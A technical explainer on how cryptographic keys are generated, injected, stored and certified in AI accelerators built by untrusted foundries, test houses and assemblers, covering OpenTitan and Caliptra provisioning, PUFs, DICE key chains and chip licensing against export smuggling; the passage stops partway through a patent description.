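# Provisioning and activating cryptographic keys in AI chips made and shipped by untrusted parties

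## Who handles an AI chip before it runs, and which keys it needs

Key provisioning is the part of chip manufacture in which a chip receives its cryptographic keys, identifiers and certificates, or generates them itself while the manufacturer records the result. In an AI accelerator, the kind of processor data centres use to train and run AI models, these values let other machines identify the chip. They also let the chip reject firmware (its built-in software) that the maker did not sign. Some proposals add another key that controls whether the accelerator can compute at all.

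The company that designs an accelerator rarely makes it. Advanced factories have become so expensive that design companies tend to own none and contract the work out, according to *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (2020). The US standards institute NIST, on its *Hardware Security* programme page, describes a complex network of companies that supply designs and raw materials and that manufacture, test, package and distribute the product. In 2026, NVIDIA listed ten partners for its Vera Rubin platform, with TSMC, SPIL, Kinsus, KYEC and UMTC for wafers and chips, and Foxconn, Pegatron, Quanta Cloud Technology, Wistron and Inventec for manufacturing and systems. A provisioning scheme has to stay secure even if a company in one of these roles, or one of its employees, is dishonest.

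Key provisioning matters to AI governance because a chip that needs permission to run is worth much less to a thief or a smuggler. The US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but exporters have had no reliable way to know who holds a chip after it leaves them. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, describes a reported case in which a smuggler used a Malaysian shell company to buy 2,400 chips through a reseller. To deceive inspectors, the smuggler first put the chips in a data centre in Malaysia, and only later sent them on to China. If each chip had needed a licence, meaning an authenticated message that grants a limited amount of use, the chips would have stopped working when the renewals ended. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes such licences, renewed by the manufacturer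 or a regulator, but notes that firms do not usually design the commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. The deterrent also fails if someone at the factory has copied or swapped the keys used to check licences.

### Keys, signatures and the hardware that holds them

With a symmetric key, two parties hold the same secret *k*. The sender uses *k* to compute a short tag for the message *m*, called a message authentication code and written MAC(*k*, *m*). The receiver checks the tag by repeating the computation and comparing the results, so anyone who can check a tag can also make one.

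Public-key signatures separate the ability to sign from the ability to verify. The signer keeps a private key, which is needed to produce a valid signature on *m*, and publishes a matching public key, which lets anyone verify the signature but doesn't help them forge one. In a certificate, the maker signs the statement "this public key belongs to chip 1234", so anyone who already trusts the maker's public key can then trust the chip's. The matching private key inside the chip is its device identity key, and a statement about the chip's identity and state signed with that key is an attestation. An eavesdropper could record an old attestation and send it again, so the verifier first sends a nonce, a value it never uses twice, and accepts only a reply whose signature covers that nonce.

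Makers keep their certificate-signing keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant computer that uses keys without releasing them. The chip stores permanent values in one-time-programmable memory, made of fuses or antifuses whose bits start at zero and cannot return to zero once set. Bits that are still zero can be set later, so this memory also needs a write lock. In CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, the tester can lock each section of the fuse memory by writing a digest of its contents.

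Caliptra is an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips. A root of trust is the small circuit and fixed code on which a chip's other security checks depend. It is among the first components to start at power-on, verifies the firmware's signature before the firmware runs, and holds the identity key. OpenTitan is another open design. The two projects' published threat models are unusually useful because most commercial chips are closed.

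### From the design house to the data centre

A chip begins as code that describes a circuit. Design software turns the code into a layout file, in effect an image of every layer. The designer sends this file to the foundry, the company that fabricates the silicon wafers. Parts of the design often come from outside firms. *LLMs and the Future of Chip Design* (2024) lists third-party design houses and the foundry as places where an attacker could insert a hardware trojan, a malicious change to the circuit. A trojan in the root of trust could leak private keys or accept a signature it should reject. A trojan inserted at the design stage ends up in every chip of the series, and a firmware update can rarely repair it.

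Research on untrusted manufacture concentrates on the foundry. *EVHA* (2022) gives two reasons: there are few advanced foundries, and a foundry sees the complete design, so it could alter a circuit in ways that are very hard to detect. *A Tutorial on Design Obfuscation* (2021) adds overbuilding, in which the foundry makes more chips than the contract calls for to sell the surplus. An overbuilt accelerator can be physically perfect, but it will lack a certificate if the maker issues exactly one for each chip it ordered. A secret hidden in the layout would not distinguish overbuilt chips from ordered ones, because the foundry has the layout and prints the same value into every die.

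The foundry normally does not know an individual chip's secret, since wafers in a flow such as Caliptra's start with blank fuses. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) treats every step of the design process as trusted except those inside the foundry. That is a sensible simplification for measuring how much room a layout leaves for extra circuitry. It would trust too many steps if applied to keys, because most opportunities to steal them come after the foundry.

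At wafer test, a test house touches probes to each die before the wafer is cut. Testing needs deep access to the circuit, through ports that are kept closed in a finished product. The first chip-specific values may also be written at this stage. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* has the tester write an identifier into each die, along with the tokens that will unlock it at later stages. The tokens reach the die in cleartext, so a dishonest tester could keep copies. The tester could also record a working die as scrap and sell it.

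A die needs memory and packaging to become an accelerator. Epoch AI's estimates of chip supply separate early-stage units, which are only a logic die, from late-stage units, which also have high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS, a form of advanced packaging. Contractors do much of this work. According to *Inside the “Trillion-Dollar Dinner”*, from the newsletter tspasemiconductor, SPIL specialises in packaging, and KYEC does wafer probing, final testing and burn-in (running chips under stress to expose early failures). Flashbots, a blockchain research organisation, says in its essay *ZTEE* that as many as ten parties may gain access to a chip during packaging, testing and the other steps before delivery.

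CHIPS Alliance describes its whole provisioning sequence as if it took place at final test, which makes the packaging and test house the best-placed attacker on keys. If factory equipment supplies the chip's secret from outside, an insider can keep a copy, or write the same secret into several chips so that they share an identity. If the chip generates its own secret, the insider can attack the certificate instead. The chip sends out its public key with a request for the maker's HSM to certify it. Someone who controls the connection can replace that public key with their own, and the HSM then signs a valid certificate for a key stored on the attacker's computer. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification, version 1.0 alone did not fully deal with this attack, and version 2.0 protects the integrity of the request.

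Josefsson's *A Security Device Threat Model* raises the reverse problem of how the process that injects a genuine secret can verify that it is writing to a good device and not a malicious one. Neither attack fits the usual allocation of blame. A table in *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) assigns cloning and overproduction to the fabrication facility, and reverse engineering to testing and recycling facilities. But a test house that can obtain false certificates can clone an identity without fabricating anything.

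Board and server assemblers mount the packaged chip, load firmware and test the complete system. In electronics generally, keys and certificates are often installed only at board test, which gives attackers an opportunity to get at them, as the trade magazine New Electronics points out. An assembler could also load altered firmware. If the fuses for the firmware-checking key are still unwritten and unlocked, the assembler could write its own public key there, and the chip would accept the assembler's firmware from then on.

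Distributors and resellers mostly handle finished goods. They can divert chips to the wrong buyers, as in the Malaysian case, or sell parts as something they are not. *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (2021), which concerns memory chips, lists recycled, re-marked, overproduced, defective and cloned parts, and parts with forged documents. A certificate check would catch a clone that lacks a valid identity key, but not a genuine accelerator that has gone to the wrong buyer.

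A secret stolen early in the supply chain may become useful only once the chip is in the data centre. CHIPS Alliance considers an attacker who obtained a chip's secret before the chip first reached its owner and who later impersonates the chip inside the owner's facility. Under a licensing scheme, the owner is also a potential attacker. OpenTitan's *Lightweight Threat Model* includes malicious owners among its attackers, and a data-centre operator may have physical access to a chip for years. Caliptra's list of physical attacks excludes any that require removing the package lid, so a governance scheme that adopted its threat model unchanged would miss some of what a determined owner could do.

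### Four values a chip may hold

| Value | What it does | If someone reads it | If someone replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique identifier | Names the chip in records and messages | Little harm, some loss of privacy | Records and messages refer to the wrong chip |
| Secret device identity key | Signs attestations | The reader can impersonate the chip | The chip loses its certified identity, or shares one that the attacker chose |
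| Public key for checking firmware | Verifies the signature on firmware | No harm | The chip runs the attacker's firmware |
| Public key for checking permission to run | Verifies licences and other messages that unlock the chip | No harm | The attacker decides whether the chip runs |

A chip proves its identity with its identity key, whose certificate ties the chip's identifier to a secret that only that chip should hold. The identifier alone is not proof, because any device can transmit any number.

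The Caliptra fuse map has a place for the first three values. It reserves 96 bytes for identity attributes, including a serial number, and 64 bytes for the secret seed from which the chip derives its identity key. For each firmware-checking key, the chip stores a 48-byte hash, a fixed-length fingerprint of the public key, which it can use to check the full key. The map lists no key for permission to run. The closest equivalents are eight 48-byte fields for public keys that authorise debugging on production chips. Vendors also get sixteen 32-byte non-secret fields, one of which could hold a 256-bit hash of the public half of a governance key, the signing key used to authorise a chip's continued use.

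Different parties might hold the firmware key and the governance key. But if the permission check is part of the firmware, whoever signs firmware can release a version without the check, even if the two keys have separate fuses.

### What must stay secret and what must stay unchanged

A secret must stay hidden from the factory, a property security engineers call secrecy or confidentiality. Everyone in the factory may know a public key, which needs only integrity, meaning protection from replacement. The published threat models use these properties to classify what they protect. OpenTitan requires both for private and symmetric keys. Trusted Firmware-A, an open-source firmware project, gives the root-of-trust public key as its example of data that attackers must not be able to tamper with, and crash reports as an example of data they must not see. CHIPS Alliance's asset table lists the secret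 seed as needing both confidentiality and integrity, and the firmware-checking keys as needing only integrity.

Of the two, secrecy is much harder to establish after the fact. A copied key works exactly as before, and Flashbots observes that the chip need not show any sign of the compromise, whereas a trojan exists physically, so an inspector may find it. An auditor who receives a finished accelerator can read out the stored hash of a public key and compare it with the published value. The auditor can also test whether the chip accepts a message signed with the right key and rejects one signed with another. No comparable test can show that nobody kept a copy of a secret.

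The difference between symmetric keys and signatures matters most for the permission to run. If a maker used one symmetric key to unlock a million accelerators, every chip would contain the key that authorises all the others, and the records of any factory that installed it might contain it too. Giving each chip its own symmetric key limits the damage if someone opens one chip and extracts its key, but the factory could still copy the keys as it wrote them. With signatures, all million chips can store the same public key, which doesn't need to be secret, and the private key never needs to be at the factory.

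Such a check still relies on the circuit being unaltered. A chip with a second, hidden public key built into its logic would report the correct hash, accept properly signed messages and reject random forgeries, but it would also accept messages signed with the hidden key's matching private key. Techniques such as split manufacturing and logic locking aim to make such alterations harder, but NIST notes that some of them lack metrics for how well they work.

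The device identity key has to be secret, so OpenTitan assumes that neither the foundry nor the packaging and test house can keep a secret. On the factory floor, it trusts only the chip and an appliance with an HSM attached. It also assumes that the foundry does not collude with the test house to defeat the appliance's check that a chip is genuine. That assumption is harder to justify for AI accelerators than for small security chips, because TSMC fabricates many of the dies and also does CoWoS packaging. Using a separate company for final test, such as KYEC, restores part of the separation between fabrication and testing.

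## Choosing where a chip's secret comes from and where it is kept

If neither the foundry nor the test house can be trusted with a secret, the safest device secret is one they never handle. A chip can get its secret from an external hardware security module (HSM), from a random number generator on the chip, or from tiny manufacturing differences in its own circuits. Where the chip stores the secret is a separate choice. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the security design of NVIDIA's H100 accelerator from patents, public documents and intercepted software traffic. It reports that the device identity key is burned during manufacturing into fuses that only one security processor on the chip can read. A buyer can learn from this how the H100 stores the key, but not whether a machine outside the chip generated it and could have kept a copy.

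### Injection by an outside HSM

With injection, an HSM generates a random value for each chip and the tester writes it into the chip's one-time-programmable memory. Whoever controls the HSM could learn the secret, and so could anyone who reads it on its way to the chip. Injection also lets the maker test one well-built random number generator instead of relying on a small one in every chip, but a fault in that generator would weaken every chip on the production line.

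Intel has used both forms of injection. Its processors with SGX, a feature that isolates sensitive code from the rest of the machine, hold two root keys in fuses. heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, relying on older documentation, reports that Intel keeps a copy of the root provisioning key in a hardware security module (HSM) but does not store the root seal key. Intel says that it generates root seal keys at random and removes all traces of them from its systems after burning them into the chips, but customers cannot verify the deletion.

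CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra limits what the injecting party learns by treating the fuse contents as ciphertext. When Caliptra starts from power-off, its hardware decrypts the fuse value with an obfuscation key that software cannot read. The result is the unique device secret (UDS), from which the chip derives its other keys. Any random value in the fuses decrypts to another random value, so a hardware security module (HSM) can inject one without knowing the resulting UDS.

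This protection fails if the injecting party also has the obfuscation key. CHIPS Alliance allows one key for a whole class of chips but prefers a unique key for each chip. If a class-wide key is built into the circuit, the foundry receives it in the layout, so a foundry employee and a tester could together compute the UDS of every chip the tester had handled. A unique key for each chip also stops anyone from writing one secret into several chips, because the same ciphertext would decrypt to a different secret in each.

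### Generation on the chip

A chip with its own random number generator can make its secret without revealing it to anyone. In the sequence CHIPS Alliance describes, factory equipment sets a request bit while the chip is in its manufacturing lifecycle state. At the next power-up, Caliptra's boot code checks the bit and the state, reads 512 bits from the internal generator and passes them to the fuse controller. It then sets a status bit to signal the factory equipment to start burning the fuses. The equipment controls the timing and voltage but does not need to have access to the value.

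If the circuit is unaltered and the test ports are closed, nobody outside the chip learns the secret. The maker needs to record only the chip's identifier, its public key and the certificate that links them. The remaining risk is the generator, which the foundry builds. The maker never sees the secret, so it cannot check the generator by examining the secret.

The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), an industry standard for deriving keys inside a chip, requires unique device secret (UDS) values to be uncorrelated and statistically unique. It also states that no key derived from the UDS can be stronger than the UDS. A long UDS can still be weak, because a faulty generator can produce 512-bit values that an attacker can guess.

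The HSM that signs certificates can reject a public key it has seen before, which would catch a generator stuck on one value but not subtler faults. Suppose a fault leaves only 2^50 possible secrets, or about 1.1 × 10^15. Among a million chips, the expected number of pairs with the same secret is roughly 10^12 / (2 × 2^50), or 0.0004, so the HSM would almost certainly see no duplicates. Yet an attacker who could derive and compare a billion public keys a second would try every possible secret in 13 days and recover the private keys of all million chips. Faulty key generation has occurred in real trusted platform modules.

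CHIPS Alliance describes an approach in which the chip mixes its own random output with a value supplied at manufacturing time. If the mixing function is sound, an attacker needs both inputs to compute the secret, so it stays safe if either the generator is weak or the supplied value leaks, but not if both happen. For a chip made by untrusted contractors, this is better than relying on either source alone, although a hardware trojan that leaks the finished secret would still defeat it.

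### Deriving a secret from manufacturing variation

A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that turns manufacturing variation into a value specific to one chip. The most common kind for storing keys uses static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory that most chips already contain. Each SRAM cell settles at 0 or 1 when the chip powers on. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, 2026) explains that small mismatches between a cell's transistors give it a preferred state, so the pattern across many cells differs between chips and mostly repeats each time the same chip powers on.

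It does not repeat perfectly. Changes in temperature or voltage flip some bits, as does ageing, and a cryptographic key with even one wrong bit is useless. The chip therefore needs helper data, which is stored information that lets it correct the errors. Creating the key and its helper data for the first time is called enrolment, and regenerating the key later is called reconstruction. Microchip's documentation for its microcontrollers describes the process:

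1. At start-up, the PUF module tests its SRAM for defects and, according to Microchip's *PUF Operations*, blocks all operations if it finds any.
2. For enrolment, the module reads the start-up bits and checks their quality. Microchip's *Enroll Operation* has it stop with an error if the quality is too low.
3. The module generates a key and the matching helper data. The key stays inside the module.
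4. Software saves the helper data in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power.
5. At a later power-up, the module combines the saved helper data with fresh start-up bits and reconstructs the same key.

For example, the correction can use five SRAM cells for each bit of a two-bit key, 1 and 0. The chip repeats each key bit five times and combines the result with the cells' start-up bits by exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match.

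| Step | Key bit 1 | Key bit 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up bits at enrolment | 10110 | 00101 |
| Key bit repeated five times | 11111 | 00000 |
| Helper data: XOR of the two rows above | 01001 | 00101 |
| Start-up bits at a later power-up | 10010 | 01101 |
| XOR of the later bits with the helper data | 11011 | 01000 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 0 |

One cell in each group flipped between the two power-ups, and the majority vote still recovered the key. Three flips in one group would have produced a wrong bit. If each cell flips independently 5 per cent of the time, a group of five gives the wrong bit about 0.12 per cent of the time, and a 256-bit key would be wrong at about one in four power-ups. Groups of 29 cells would bring the key's failure rate below one in a billion but would need 7,424 cells, so practical designs use more efficient error-correcting codes, which need fewer cells.

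NXP's *LPC55Sxx usage of the PUF and Hash Crypt to AES coding* (2019) describes a module that reconstructs a 256-bit root key in this general way. The Chinese edition, *LPC55Sxx 将 PUF 和 Hash Crypt 用于 AES 编码* (2019), gives a worst-case failure rate below one in a billion reconstructions. At that rate, fewer than two failures would be expected if a million accelerators were restarted daily for five years, which is about 1.8 billion reconstructions. However, the figure is for a microcontroller, and an accelerator that runs hot for years may age differently.

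Microchip says that its helper data contains no information about the key and can go in unprotected memory. In the worked example, that is true only if each start-up bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. From the helper data 01001, an attacker can work out that the original bits were either 10110, which means the key bit is 1, or 01001, which means it is 0. If every cell came up as 1 with 90 per cent probability, 10110 would be nine times as likely as 01001, and the attacker could guess with 90 per cent confidence that the key bit is 1. Because biased start-up bits let helper data leak information about the key, a PUF design needs measurements of this bias from real chips, including chips from different wafers.

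The helper data must also stay intact. Microchip's *Enrollment* notes that each enrolment typically produces a new key, so a chip that loses its helper data usually cannot get its old key back by enrolling again. The maker may want to keep a backup of the helper data with the chip's certificate. The maker should disable the enrolment command after provisioning, as Microchip's driver allows, or someone could give the chip a new key that its certificate does not cover.

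Nobody outside the chip needs to know a PUF-derived key, but a tester who could read the raw start-up bits and the helper data could compute it. The maker therefore has to block that access before the chip leaves its control. Synopsys, which sells PUF technology, advertises SRAM PUFs as secure even in an untrustworthy supply chain. That claim is fair for key copying, since the factory has no key to copy, but a dishonest test house could still get its own public key certified in place of the chip's.

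PUF vendors commonly call the helper data an "activation code". This data helps a chip reconstruct its own key but does not give the chip permission to run. An activation message, by contrast, unlocks a function on one named chip, which accepts the message only after checking who issued it. A Micron patent, *Leveraging a trusted party third-party HSM and database* (Dover, 2022), uses "activation code" differently, for a code that a key server computes for each chip. A partner company combines this code with the chip's response to produce a new shared key.

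### Storage in fuses, antifuses or PUF-derived form

A fuse is a thin conducting link that a programming current breaks. An antifuse starts out as an insulator, and a programming voltage forms a conducting path through it. Both keep their contents without power for the life of the chip and give the same value at any normal temperature. Both also hold the secret in physical form, though antifuses are usually harder to read under a microscope because a blown fuse tends to leave a more visible mark.

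NXP argues that an attacker who opens a chip's package can read its fuses. A PUF-derived key leaves less to find because, as NXP's *Secure Storage with SRAM* points out, no key is present on the chip while the SRAM has no power. NXP sells chips with PUFs, so it has an interest in this comparison. Its argument also covers only a chip that is switched off. A running chip has to reconstruct the key to use it, and faulty software or an open debug port could expose it then. Fuse-based keys face the same risk. In 2024 a researcher claimed to have extracted both SGX root keys, and Intel (2024) replied that the work relied on old, mitigated vulnerabilities in machines that lacked its latest protections.

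A chip can also combine these forms of storage. NXP's *LPC55Sxx Usage of the Physically Unclonable Function and Hash Crypt* (2023) describes chips that encrypt other keys with a root key from the PUF and store only the encrypted versions. A maker could protect an injected secret this way, or use a PUF to supply the obfuscation key for Caliptra's fuses. The PUF would then protect the stored copy from someone who opens the chip, but it would not protect a copy that the HSM kept.

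The public key that checks licences is not secret, so fuses or antifuses with a write lock are enough for it.

### How later keys depend on the first secret

A chip that used its UDS directly for every purpose would expose it to every program that needed a key. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), the method in the Trusted Computing Group standard, avoids this by deriving a new secret from the UDS and the firmware. After a reset, the engine has sole access to the UDS. It computes a hash of the first measured code (FMC), which is the first code or configuration to take effect after the engine finishes. It then combines the two values in one of these ways:

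CDI = H(UDS ‖ H(FMC))

CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(FMC))

Here H is a hash function, ‖ joins two values end to end, and HMAC is a message authentication code built from a hash function. The result is called the compound device identifier (CDI), but despite its name the chip must keep it secret. The Trusted Computing Group notes that HMAC protects the UDS better than a simple hash does. After computing the CDI, the engine blocks access to the UDS, erases any traces of it from memory and passes only the CDI to the firmware.

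If an attacker replaces the firmware, its hash changes and the chip derives a different CDI. The malicious firmware cannot calculate the old CDI because it cannot read the UDS. A legitimate security patch also changes the CDI, so the keys derived from it need new certificates. Changing the engine does not change the CDI, because the engine does not measure itself. The standard permits engines that the manufacturer can update, so anyone relying on such a chip has to trust the manufacturer's update process.

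Caliptra extends this into a chain of keys. In the CHIPS Alliance specification, each key in the chain signs a certificate for the next:

| Key | Derived from | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Initial device identity (IDevID) | UDS | Never |
| Local device identity (LDevID) | UDS and random values added after manufacture | When the owner adds new random values |
| First firmware key | The LDevID secret, a hash of the first firmware, the owner's public-key hash and the security state | When any of these changes, for example when someone enables debugging |
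| Runtime firmware key | The first firmware secret and a hash of the runtime firmware | When either input changes |

The maker certifies the IDevID key once, in the factory, and firmware updates don't affect it. The two firmware keys are tied to the code the chip loaded. A verifier who follows the certificates from the maker down to the runtime key can tell which chip signed an attestation and which firmware that chip was running.

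Everything in the chain depends on the UDS. Firmware hashes are not secret, so a thief who has the UDS can calculate the firmware keys for any approved version and sign false attestations with them. The random values added after manufacture, which CHIPS Alliance calls field entropy, are meant to limit this risk. When the chip arrives, the owner has it program these values, so a thief who copied the UDS in the factory cannot derive the resulting LDevID key. The owner registers the new key and checks the chip against it from then on.

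This works only if the thief cannot interfere with registration, because someone who holds the UDS could certify a false LDevID key. CHIPS Alliance therefore tells owners not to rely on the IDevID signature alone during registration. Field entropy is limited to 32 bytes of one-time-programmable fuses, so a second-hand buyer may find them already used. Field entropy offers less to a regulator who distrusts the owner, because the owner controls registration. OpenTitan similarly separates a creator identity, set only at manufacture, from an owner identity that can be set later.

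### Matching the source to the job

For attestation, only the chip needs its private key, so the maker should choose a source that gives nobody else a copy. The chip can generate the key itself or derive it from a well-tested PUF. Mixing in a value from an HSM protects against a weak random number generator on the chip. The maker can also inject the key, but then everyone who relies on the attestations has to trust the maker to have deleted its copies.

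If licensing uses symmetric keys, the licence issuer must hold the same secret key as the chip. In Dover's patent, the manufacturer uploads each chip's identifier and secret to a key server, which can protect the records with an HSM. Injection suits this arrangement because the secret already exists outside the chip. A chip that generates its own secret could instead send the licence issuer an encrypted copy during provisioning. In either case, a thief who stole the database of secrets could unlock every chip listed in it.

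Attestation and symmetric licensing should use separate keys. A chip could derive the licence key with a formula such as HMAC(UDS, "licence") and export only that key, so a leak from the issuer's database would not let anyone forge attestations. The licence key should not depend on the firmware hash, or each firmware update would leave the chip and the issuer with different keys.

A chip that only checks signed licences needs the issuer's public key, a locked identifier and a way to reject old messages, but no secret. However, if someone writes a licensed chip's identifier into an overbuilt chip, the issuer cannot tell which of the two is requesting a licence. An issuer that needs to tell them apart must also require attestation, for which the chip needs a secret.

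| What the chip must do | Suitable source of the secret | What to record outside the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Attest to its identity and firmware | On-chip generator, preferably mixed with an HSM value, or a tested PUF | Identifier, public key and certificate, plus a backup of any helper data |
| Check licences made with a symmetric key | Injection by an HSM, or on-chip generation with one encrypted export | Identifier and licence key for every chip, held in an HSM |
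| Check signed licences only | None | Identifier and the issuer's public key |
| Check signed licences and prove which chip is asking | As for attestation | As for attestation, plus the issuer's public key |

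## Provisioning keys on a factory floor that is not trusted

A chip also needs a certificate, whether it generates its own secret or receives one. The maker usually has to deliver the certificate through equipment that a contractor runs. OpenTitan publishes a detailed procedure for this, called personalisation because it gives each chip its own identity and secrets. OpenTitan trusts neither the foundry nor the test house with secrets, so the procedure has to hide the chip's secrets and the maker's certificate-signing keys from both.

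### The equipment

The test house operates the tester, which loads software into the chip and carries messages to and from it. A provisioning appliance, which is a server with an HSM attached, sits in the same factory and runs only software that the maker has signed. The maker's provisioning service authenticates each appliance over the internet, then sends it a list of chip identifiers and the secrets it needs to sign certificates, all encrypted. A separate online registry stores the certificates and a list of those the maker has revoked.

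A local appliance can keep working when the factory's internet connection drops, and OpenTitan requires it to hold messages until the connection returns. But it also puts the means to sign certificates in a building the maker does not control. OpenTitan limits the damage by using an intermediate signing key, which a higher key has certified. If someone steals an appliance, the maker can revoke the intermediate key and keep the root key.

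### Injecting a secret through the tester

In OpenTitan's injection variant, the appliance generates the chip's secrets and the tester relays them in encrypted form:

1. The tester reads the chip's identifier and unlocks the chip with tokens from the appliance.
2. The tester loads the personalisation software, and the chip's boot code verifies the signature on it. Nobody can turn this check off, so the test house cannot load its own program to print out the secrets.
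3. The chip generates a temporary key pair, with private key *r* and public key *R*. It sends *R*, its identifier and the tag MAC(*a*, *R* ‖ identifier). Here *a* is an authentication key that only the chip and the appliance should know. (The full message also has a fixed label and a length field.)
4. The appliance recomputes the tag. A match means that the sender holds *a* and that nobody has replaced *R* on the way.
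5. The appliance generates the device secrets and a certificate, encrypts them for the holder of *r*, and passes the result to the tester.
6. The chip decrypts the message, checks it and writes the secrets into its one-time-programmable and flash memory.
7. The tester loads the factory firmware. The chip derives its identity key, compares the public half with the certificate and reports the result.
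8. The appliance sends the certificate to the registry.

Two of the chip's three secret memory partitions stay empty until personalisation, according to OpenTitan's *Manufacturing Firmware*. A chip stolen before then works but has no cryptographic identity.

The encryption in step 5 uses elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman, a method by which two parties reach the same secret value while exchanging only public keys. Each public key is a private number multiplied by a fixed point *G* on the curve, so *R* = *rG*. The appliance has a long-term private key *s*, with public key *S* = *sG*, and makes a fresh private key *e* for each message, with public key *E* = *eG*. Both sides can then compute the same two values:

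Z₁ = *eR* = *rE*

Z₂ = *sR* = *rS*

The appliance calculates Z₁ and Z₂ using the middle expressions, and the chip calculates them using the ones on the right. A key-derivation function then turns Z₁ and Z₂ into the encryption key. The tester has access to *R*, *S* and *E* but none of the private numbers, so it cannot calculate Z₁ or Z₂.

Z₂ authenticates the appliance. The signed personalisation software lists the acceptable values of *S*, so a tester cannot send the chip secrets of its own choosing unless it has stolen a matching *s*. Z₁ protects old messages. The chip erases *r* after personalisation, and if the appliance also erases *e*, someone who recorded the factory traffic and later stole *s* still could not decrypt that traffic.

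The message also carries a context value taken from the chip's identifier, and the chip rejects the message if this value is wrong. OpenTitan tells manufacturers to add an increasing counter to the context value.

OpenTitan's decryption pseudocode mistakenly generates a new private key where the chip should use *r*, and it swaps the encryption and authentication keys. A chip that followed it literally would reject every valid message, so anyone implementing the scheme should work from the NIST key-agreement standard that OpenTitan cites, not from the pseudocode.

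In OpenTitan's description, the tester has the appliance verify the chip's tag and aborts personalisation if the check fails. But in an untrusted factory, the test house controls the tester and could modify it to continue. The appliance itself should therefore produce no secrets or certificate until it has verified the tag.

### When the chip makes its own secret

In OpenTitan's self-generated variant, the chip creates its secrets with its own random number generator, stores them and locks the fuses. It then sends out its identity public key *P*, its identifier and a tag made with *a*. The appliance checks the tag, signs a certificate for *P* and returns it with another tag, which lets the chip check that nobody altered the certificate. No private key or device secret leaves the chip.

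The variants differ in what an attacker gains from each kind of theft or fault:

| What goes wrong | Injection | Self-generation |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies device secrets from the appliance | The thief can impersonate those chips | The appliance has no device secrets |
| Someone records the factory traffic and learns *r* | The thief can decrypt the chip's secrets | The traffic contains no device secrets |
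| Someone steals *a* | The thief can pose as a new chip and obtain an identity | The same |
| Someone steals the certificate-signing key | The thief can certify any key | The same |
| The chip's random number generator is weak | Someone who recorded the traffic may guess *r* and decrypt the secrets | Anyone may guess the identity key |

The last row weakens a common argument for injection, which is that an HSM can supply a high-quality secret. In OpenTitan's scheme, the chip's own generator produces *r*, which protects that secret in transit. An attacker who guesses *r* can calculate both *rE* and *rS* from public values. Injection still limits the exposure to people who recorded the traffic at the factory, whereas anyone who sees the chip's certificate can attack a guessable identity key.

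Self-generation removes the exposures in the first two rows, but both variants still depend on the authentication key *a*.

### Why first contact is hard

Before personalisation, a chip has no certified key to prove its identity, so the appliance has to determine whether the public key it receives belongs to a genuine chip or to someone's laptop. To prove that it is genuine, the chip needs something the laptop lacks, which someone must have put in the chip earlier in the supply chain.

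OpenTitan calls the mechanism that produces *a* the authentication function but keeps its details out of the public document. The obvious choices all involve trusting somebody:

- The designer could build one secret into the circuit of every chip. The foundry would receive it in the layout.
- The wafer tester could write a different secret into each die. Whoever operates that tester could copy the secrets.
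- The chip could combine a secret in the circuit with a value from wafer test. An attacker would then need both parts.

The combined approach fits OpenTitan's assumption that the foundry and the test house do not collude, although OpenTitan does not confirm that its function works this way. With this approach, an attacker might need only one colluding employee at each company, or could hack into both companies. A foundry that also performed wafer test would hold both parts without outside help. OpenTitan says it has considered some mitigations for collusion but does not describe them.

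Suppose attackers obtain *a* for a die that the factory has scrapped. They generate a key pair on a laptop, attach the die's identifier and compute a valid tag. In the self-generated variant, the appliance certifies the laptop's public key. In the injection variant, it encrypts a complete set of device secrets for the laptop. Either way, a computer anywhere in the world can sign attestations as if it were an accelerator, and a regulator who counts chips by their attestations would count an accelerator that does not exist.

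The attackers could also use the identifier of a working chip. With injection, they could not pass the stolen secrets to that chip because they lack *s*. The chip would need another certificate to work normally, and the registry would then contain two certificates for one identifier. A maker that looks for such duplicates might catch the theft.

Trust in the appliance matters even more. In the injection variant, a compromised appliance could keep a copy of every secret while issuing exactly one certificate per chip, and the records would look normal. If the chips generate their own keys, the appliance would have to certify false keys instead. The HSM could limit this by keeping its own list of identifiers and refusing to sign twice for the same one, but only if the list and the check are inside the HSM, where altered appliance software cannot reach them.

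Caliptra handles first contact in a similar way. In the CHIPS Alliance sequence, the chip produces a certificate request with an HMAC, the tester forwards both, and the HSM checks the HMAC before it endorses the certificate. The provisioning guide does not specify where the HMAC key comes from, so a company adopting Caliptra has to decide that itself. It should consider who could learn the key and whether one leak would affect a single chip or the whole series.

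Later provisioning is much easier. When a new owner wants to add secrets to an OpenTitan chip, the chip generates another temporary key pair and signs the public key with an identity key. The owner's server verifies the signature using the chip's certificates and the owner's device registry, then encrypts the new secrets for that chip. This can happen in a data centre years after manufacture, and the owner and the chip don't need a shared secret beforehand. It is therefore sensible to establish only one identity at the factory and send everything else once the chip can prove its identity.

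### Combining a built-in secret with another company's key

*Secure provisioning in an untrusted environment* (Hartley, Tkacik and colleagues, 2015), a patent for the chip company Freescale, describes a different way to handle first contact. A chip manufacturer makes the chip, a product company designs a device around it, and a contractor builds the device. The product company wants to send confidential software to genuine chips at the contractor's factory and to stop the contractor from building extra devices.

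The chip manufacturer puts three secret values into every copy of the chip: one in the logic gates, one in fuses and one in read-only memory. The product company then creates a key pair for signing software. The hash of its public key is the trust anchor, a fixed value against which the chip checks other keys. The chip derives a private key from all four values:

private key = F(logic secret, fuse secret, memory secret, trust anchor)

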